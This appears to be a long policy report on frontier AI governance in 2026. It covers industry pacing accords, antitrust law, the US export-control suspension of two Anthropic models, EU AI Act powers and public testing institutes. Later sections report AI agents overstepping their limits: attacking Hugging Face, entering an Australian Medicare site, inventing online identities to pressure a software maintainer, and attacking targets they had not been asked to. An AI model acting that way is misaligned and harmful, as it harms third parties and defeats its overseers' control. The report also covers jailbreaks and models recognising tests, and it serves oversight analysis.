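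Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The companies did not promise to delay anything. The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord does not specify who the auditors will be, what they will test or how much they will see. A company could therefore hire an auditor for two weeks a year and still claim to comply.

Londoño sees one possible way to enforce companies' public promises: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that broke such a promise. The agency would still need evidence, and a vague promise is hard to break. For example, almost anything a large company already does would probably satisfy a promise of "robust internal controls".

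Experience in other industries suggests that the lack of penalties matters. American chemical companies created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme had no serious sanctions at the time, so a company could join for the good publicity and change little.

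American nuclear operators set up stronger self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An institute they founded inspects and grades every plant, and a poor grade can raise the operator's insurance costs. A federal regulator can also close an unsafe plant. The AI companies' meetings could produce useful standards, but no insurer or regulator yet enforces such standards in this way.

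### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The second step of Amodei's plan could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that a pacing deal could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Businesses that lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

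An agreement among AI companies to slow development might violate antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike pollution controls, which protected the public, the technology AI companies would be slowing might endanger it. But courts are wary of safety as a justification for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work.

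The law allows a company to pause alone, so none of the 2026 pauses needed permission. A pause becomes legally risky when it depends on another company's. Tech Trenches describes a pledge that Anthropic made in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. In an assurance game, such a promise could help everyone slow down safely. But even making this kind of offer in public can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war.

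Congress has created some exceptions to antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust damages that registered joint research ventures can face and requires courts to consider the ventures' benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Congress wrote the Act mainly for companies that want to do research together, so it is a poor fit for agreements to do less research.

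Trump's signature on the accord would not make a pacing deal legal either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by saying government officials knew of it and approved it. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would also solve the problem, because the companies would not need a deal with each other.

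The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel that would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. This objection is a reason to keep any waiver narrow. Companies could share test methods and incident reports with fairly little legal risk, and a waiver for timed safety pauses would not have to let them discuss prices or customers. A government agency could also decide when a pause began and ended. But the pause would then no longer be industry self-restraint, and Amodei says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

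### Restraint on the companies' own terms

The most optimistic reading of 2026 is that companies can slow down without ruining themselves. Anthropic's latest delay did not follow an accident. Amodei has also said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost much of its lead as a result. Investors do not seem to have minded the latest delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced it, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

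But the pauses with known lengths were short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the median time that one model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial cost, but nearly nine such delays would add up to one of the extra years he wants for safety research.

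Most of the restraint also followed a visible failure, when continuing would have been dangerous and embarrassing. Stopping after a failure is useful, since companies in some industries carry on after an accident, but it offers little protection against a first disaster that comes without warning.

Companies can also hold back a release more easily than they can hold back research. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally, perhaps to build the next one, so it appears restrained to the public while it continues to compete. Delaying pretraining is stronger evidence of restraint because it postpones the next model. Even then, Anthropic could keep improving its existing models, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

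The next test is in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if they are not. Doing so while Google and OpenAI kept releasing new models would be the best evidence so far that a company can keep its promise despite competition. If training starts on schedule, the public will need an evaluator who has access to the safeguards and permission to publish to know whether they were good enough.

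## Can governments compel private developers across borders?

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer in the world. No other government could have done that. A state has the most power over a developer whose offices, staff and bank accounts are on its territory. A state where the developer only sells its products can fine it and close the local market to it, but has much less control over what happens in the laboratory.

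### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It disabled both models for all customers because that was the only sure way to comply. Its other models stayed online.

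Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If so, the order blocked access to an ability people could easily find elsewhere. But Anthropic ran this test itself, and officials had reason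 to worry about what else the method might unlock. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The government relented in two stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

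By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to show the government its most capable models before release, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government tests. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department cited these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. That right makes these promises harder to drop than the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February.

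Compulsion also achieved what persuasion had not. Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to Bove.

### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the usual public consultation, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. The department has sent such letters fairly often to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, another legal publication.

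An AI model on a company's own servers fits this system badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals, including civilians in other countries who are hard to fit into that category.

The other problem is whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. American law treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

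The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules exempt finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from one to its source code. Lawfare, by contrast, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

Anthropic complied with the order within hours. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, before the order had been tested in court. A home government can therefore stop a model for weeks even if its legal argument turns out to be wrong, which is useful in an emergency but worrying otherwise.

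The order restricted only who could use two models. It did not forbid Anthropic to train their successors, although locking out the company's foreign staff would presumably have slowed that work.

### How allied governments reacted

The ban applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but Britain had no say in the model's withdrawal. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it.

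A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI* reports that the Commission had presented plans for technological sovereignty only a week before, and that many European politicians now wanted Europe to build its own frontier models quickly. Canada's leader argued that the episode showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

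The Decoder reports that researchers disagreed about the remedy in statements published by the Science Media Center. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint European investment modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that Europe could not build competitors to Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger has the stronger case for the next few years, because Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity needed to build competitors.

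At the G7 summit in Évian, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would let allies keep their access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). None of these responses would give allies a say in when a dangerous model should go offline. Several would add frontier developers that international oversight would also have to cover.

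### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) required agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified test to help decide which models qualify.

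The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the order in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

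The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. As written, the review covers cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would fall outside it.

Foreign governments would learn little from the reviews. Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that agencies need not send even an unclassified summary to Congress. The administration later refused to publish the finished framework, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*.

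The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. The Commerce Department imposed one anyway under a different law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Dean Ball, who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice and nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

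He was right that the government had no standard. He was too gloomy in predicting that it would keep refusing general releases until it had one, since Fable 5 came back within weeks. But a developer that declines the voluntary review now has reason to think the government could refuse its release.

### State laws and the new Congress

Representative Lori Trahan says "there's no federal law on the books" for building, testing or deploying the most powerful AI systems, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Some states have passed their own laws.

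California's law, in effect since January 2026, matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Large developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences. Neither state requires a licence before release. Illinois has also passed a binding law for frontier developers.

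Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court, and Congress could override them.

The Congress elected in November 2026 may be readier to pass a federal law, but Trump could veto it. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it could need 40 House Republicans and would need 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports might attract that much support. A strong law on testing or pacing probably would not.

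### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several ways:

- it can require documents and information from the developer;
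- if those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself, and can ask for access to source code;
- it can tell the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk;
- it can tell the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it.

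A fine of $1.2 billion equals about eleven days of the larger company's sales, and California's $1 million equals about thirteen minutes. Even the European maximum might not deter a company that expected to gain much more by releasing a model before its rivals, particularly if it thought the Commission would take years to act. The power to restrict sales is therefore at least as important as the fine, because a company under restriction would keep losing money until it complied.

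No fine or sales restriction on a general-purpose model is publicly known so far. Requests for information can stay confidential, so the Commission may be doing more than outsiders can see. Its main visible work came before its enforcement powers began, when it published guidelines and a code of practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

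Four months is a short time for an EU investigation. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Musk's social network, under a different law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that speed, the model under investigation would be obsolete before the Commission decided.

During the Fable 5 suspension, the Commission said that it was assessing the practical effects. It had no power to bring the model back.

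### Two plans for joint market conditions

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, to act together. Under their plan, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would let a developer sell in their combined markets only if it accepted common safety requirements. These would include compulsory testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on red lines in time for the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

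Together, these economies are roughly as large as the American one, so a developer would lose a great deal by ignoring them. But getting them to agree would be difficult. India and Japan did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, even though it asked much less of them.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a more formal system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would certify countries rather than companies:

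1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and regulates the developers on its territory.
3. An international body checks whether the state's rules and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Members refuse to import goods that use AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports of AI chips to them.

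The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. For AI, the main attraction of certification is that exporters would lobby for regulation. If American software companies could not sell in Europe or India because the United States lacked a certificate, they would have a strong reason to ask Congress for the law needed to get one. National regulators would inspect developers, so the international body would not have to inspect every developer itself.

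The import ban would be hard to apply. Within a few years, almost all software and many physical goods may involve AI at some stage. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer in Detroit used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Members would probably have to start by applying the ban to AI services and the products of a few named developers.

### A developer may leave the market

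Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion makes 25% of its sales in a group of countries that set joint conditions and 0.1% in one small country outside the group. If it keeps half of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, it earns $5 billion a year from the group and $20 million from the small country. It would be worth accepting tests and audits that cost $200 million a year to keep selling in the group, but not to keep selling in the small country alone.

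Foreign developers have both complied with national regulators and rejected their authority. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. When the same authority investigated DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's service, but Italians could still download its open-weight models.

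A company could also release the model elsewhere first, which would cost it less than leaving. If the joint tests take six weeks, customers in the group get the model six weeks late and everyone else gets it on the original date. That does little to protect the group from a hacker in another country. The tests would help more if they found a flaw and the developer fixed it everywhere. The developer quite likely would, because separate versions for separate markets cost money. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this tendency the Brussels effect in 2012 because many companies follow EU rules worldwide for convenience.

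Under certification, a company whose home country lacked a certificate could not satisfy the members by improving its own conduct. This gives companies a strong incentive to seek better laws, but it is rather unfair to a careful developer in a country with lax rules. Members could exempt such developers, though every exemption would weaken the pressure on the government.

### The home government may retaliate

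The United States has punished other countries for regulating its technology companies. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In December, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton from entering the country. Breton is a former EU commissioner closely associated with the law behind the fine. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it was in a weak position alone. A large group of countries would be harder to pressure, which is one of the better arguments for joint conditions.

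But since the Fable 5 suspension, the United States can also threaten to cut off a group's access to American models, which would leave the members with few good substitutes outside China. At a meeting in Ottawa days after the suspension began, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the chips to back up such a call, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A policy advocate at the meeting reported that some staff at American developers wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. Their support would not protect Canada from a tariff, however.

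Middle powers have some leverage, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that American AI companies need. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a possible bargain in which middle powers keep supplying the chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. It suggests that allies could demand kill switches on American data centres to stop Washington from breaking the deal later. No American president seems likely to agree to this.

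Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argues that a joint effort by middle powers is crucial but should stay modest and preserve choice and bargaining power. If these countries set conditions for access to their markets, that advice would favour starting with a common test that American companies could pass at little cost. The White House would find it awkward to retaliate against a test that resembled its own voluntary review. Banning all American AI products because the United States was not certified would invite much harsher retaliation, so certification of countries would probably have to wait until Washington wanted to join.

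### Conditions on sale may miss what happens inside the company

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and they could attack a target whether or not it was a customer. A rule that applied only once a product was on sale would have come too late. The AI Act has the same weakness because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research and never sold it in Europe could stay largely outside the Act.

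The exemption has limits. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the Act's compute threshold, which may be before training ends. Buyers could also refuse all of a developer's products unless outside evaluators could examine its internal work. LaForge and Orr's audits could cover that work if the members wrote them broadly enough. A developer would dislike this scrutiny much more than a test of a finished model, and its home government might call it espionage.

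Certification would handle internal use better in theory, since the international body could refuse a certificate to any country that did not regulate training. California has made a small start with a law that requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and sending them to the state does not inform foreign governments. Those governments could learn more only if the United States passed a law allowing it or the developer agreed.

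## Can public bodies test and monitor models as fast as companies build them?

Public bodies can test a leading model quickly when its developer cooperates, but they are much worse at finding out when something goes wrong inside a company. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a jump in the hacking ability of an Anthropic model that the public could not yet use. Two months later an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it for twelve weeks.

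### Who does the testing

AISI is the best-funded public tester of frontier AI, with about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry that runs AISI, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on access agreements with developers.

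AISI's American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department called CAISI, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. Congress gave the centre's parent agency $1.85 billion and set aside $10 million of that for the centre, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which would still be less than a fifth of AISI's.

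CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that a director hired in April lost the job within days and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the parent agency has been filling in since. In June a Republican senator asked the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November it had stopped publishing them, and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three senior officials there. Being closer to the president might bring the centre more money, but other governments cannot learn from results that are not shared with them.

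The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. It has about 125 staff (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*), but the unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' results (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*).

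Japan's institute, founded in 2024, works mainly on testing guides and standards. China's closest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and research institutes. The Cyberspace Administration holds the legal power in China, and it reviews chatbots and similar services before companies can offer them to the public. Its reviews have concentrated on politically sensitive content, so other countries can learn little from its approval about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

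| Body | Budget | Staff | Legal powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year (2026); £120 million more promised in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff (2025–26) | None | Agreements with the major developers |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year (November 2026); $15 million by IFP's count | Small; no permanent director (November 2026) | None of its own | Voluntary, including a review of up to 30 days (since June 2026) |
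| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | About 125 (autumn 2026), with 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026) | Can demand information, evaluate models and restrict sales (since August 2026) | By agreement or formal demand |
| Japan AISI | Part of a government IT agency's budget | About 30 (2025) | None | By agreement |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None published (2025) | Members' own researchers | None; the Cyberspace Administration approves public services (since 2023) | Through its members |

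Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*, though this small news site gives no source for the figure. If it is roughly right, the company spends the equivalent of AISI's annual budget in under three days and CAISSI's in about seven hours.

That comparison is a little unfair, because much of the money pays for computing power, and testing a model doesn't require building one. Staff numbers are a better guide. The 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter on pacing outnumber AISI's technical staff by about five to one, and AISI also has to examine several other companies' models.

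### How a test before release works

A typical test has five steps:

1. The developer agrees to give access. In Britain and the United States it can refuse.
2. The developer supplies a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model that may still be in training. It may also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that the testers can see what the model could do if someone got round them.
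3. The testers set a task inside an isolated computer system. They decide which tools the model can use and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can process.
4. They run the task several times, because results vary, then score each attempt and study the record of what the model did.
5. They send the results to the developer and to their own government.

If the test result is bad, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or limit it to vetted customers. It can also release the model anyway. AISI cannot stop a release, but the European Commission can within the EU, and so can the US government, as with Fable 5.

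The developer also largely decides how long testers get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's models had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If so, a week may be enough to confirm an ability that testers already suspect, but it is too short to find one they don't expect.

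### What AISI has found

AISI's best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

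By May, AISI had a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulated attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good versions that succeeded nine times between them would differ by three or more successes over a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. A government that had tested only the first version would have had an outdated result within weeks, even though the model still had the same name.

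OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic was not the only company with this capability for long. The practical danger is less clear because the simulated networks had no defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access, but cannot say whether it could attack a well-defended one.

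In July AISI had an accident of its own. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with the developers' filters turned off and the models connected to the live internet. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

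These numbers are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort. Errors in some of the instructions also led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules, and AISI does not yet know how far the agent believed the whole situation was fictional. However, agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

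Even AISI, the best-funded public tester, had fallen behind the models it was testing. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, entirely in simulation. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra completed an attack on targets it had not been asked to attack in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A government would want this kind of warning before a release, but AISI published it on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI and British officials may well have known earlier, but other governments had to wait for publication.

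### What the institutes learned by testing together

The international network of institutes ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and mid-2025. The first was a trial run on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

The second had the clearest findings. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how the institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The institutes also used an AI model to grade the answers, but its grades did not always match those of human reviewers. The differences between languages fit what Vukosi Marivate told the UN about African languages.

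The third exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out hacking tasks. The institutes focused on how to run such tests and deliberately drew few conclusions about the models.

Joint testing has improved methods more than it has informed decisions about particular releases. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can test without permission, so the exercises do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would let ten governments examine an unreleased model together.

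### Tests wear out, and access can disappear

No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI also has six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage.

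In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models have since exceeded that trend. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks four times as long as they can today in about nine months. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, but it has to find human experts willing to spend days on them for comparison.

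Better tests also cost more. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the 32-step attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do. A poor country's institute could run the same test as Britain's on a smaller budget and wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

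A test can also lose its value if developers train models on its questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an executive at Scale AI, an American data company, says the company kept the contents of its new test secret for this reason. Scale built the test with CAISSI, using 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Because the questions are secret, outside chemists cannot check their quality.

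A reassuring result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one, because models can sometimes recognise a test.

Testers can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to them. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control order, The New Indian Express reports, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Britain also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits to use their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is three times AISI's annual budget, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

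### How outsiders learned of two break-ins

OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, at least nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and confirmed this publicly the same week. No public body seems to have noticed the attack before either company did.

Independent accounts took longer, with METR and Redwood Research publishing theirs on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at about the same time. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.

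The Commission says it has sent more than 30 requests, but that figure does not show how large its safety investigation is. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and summaries of their training data. A separate set of requests covered safety and security, and the Commission has not named the developers that received them.

Disclosure was much slower in the Australian case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached non-public files. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox. The government found out 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. Australia's prime minister told the public on 23 September.

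An Australian government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The delay would have mattered far more if it had. Görgen adds that OpenAI left the case off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol days after notifying Australia.

OpenAI also failed to notice when its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions. AISI did better with its own accident. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, an alarm went off on 28 July, and staff had stopped every run within an hour. But the alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for that particular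 test.

### Would mandatory incident reports have helped?

A reporting rule shortens only the time between a company's discovery and its report. Under a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI could have told Australia about the Medicare case as late as 4 August, 47 days after the access, even if it learned of the case on 1 August. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents properly, because a duty to report whatever they find otherwise gives them a reason to look less carefully.

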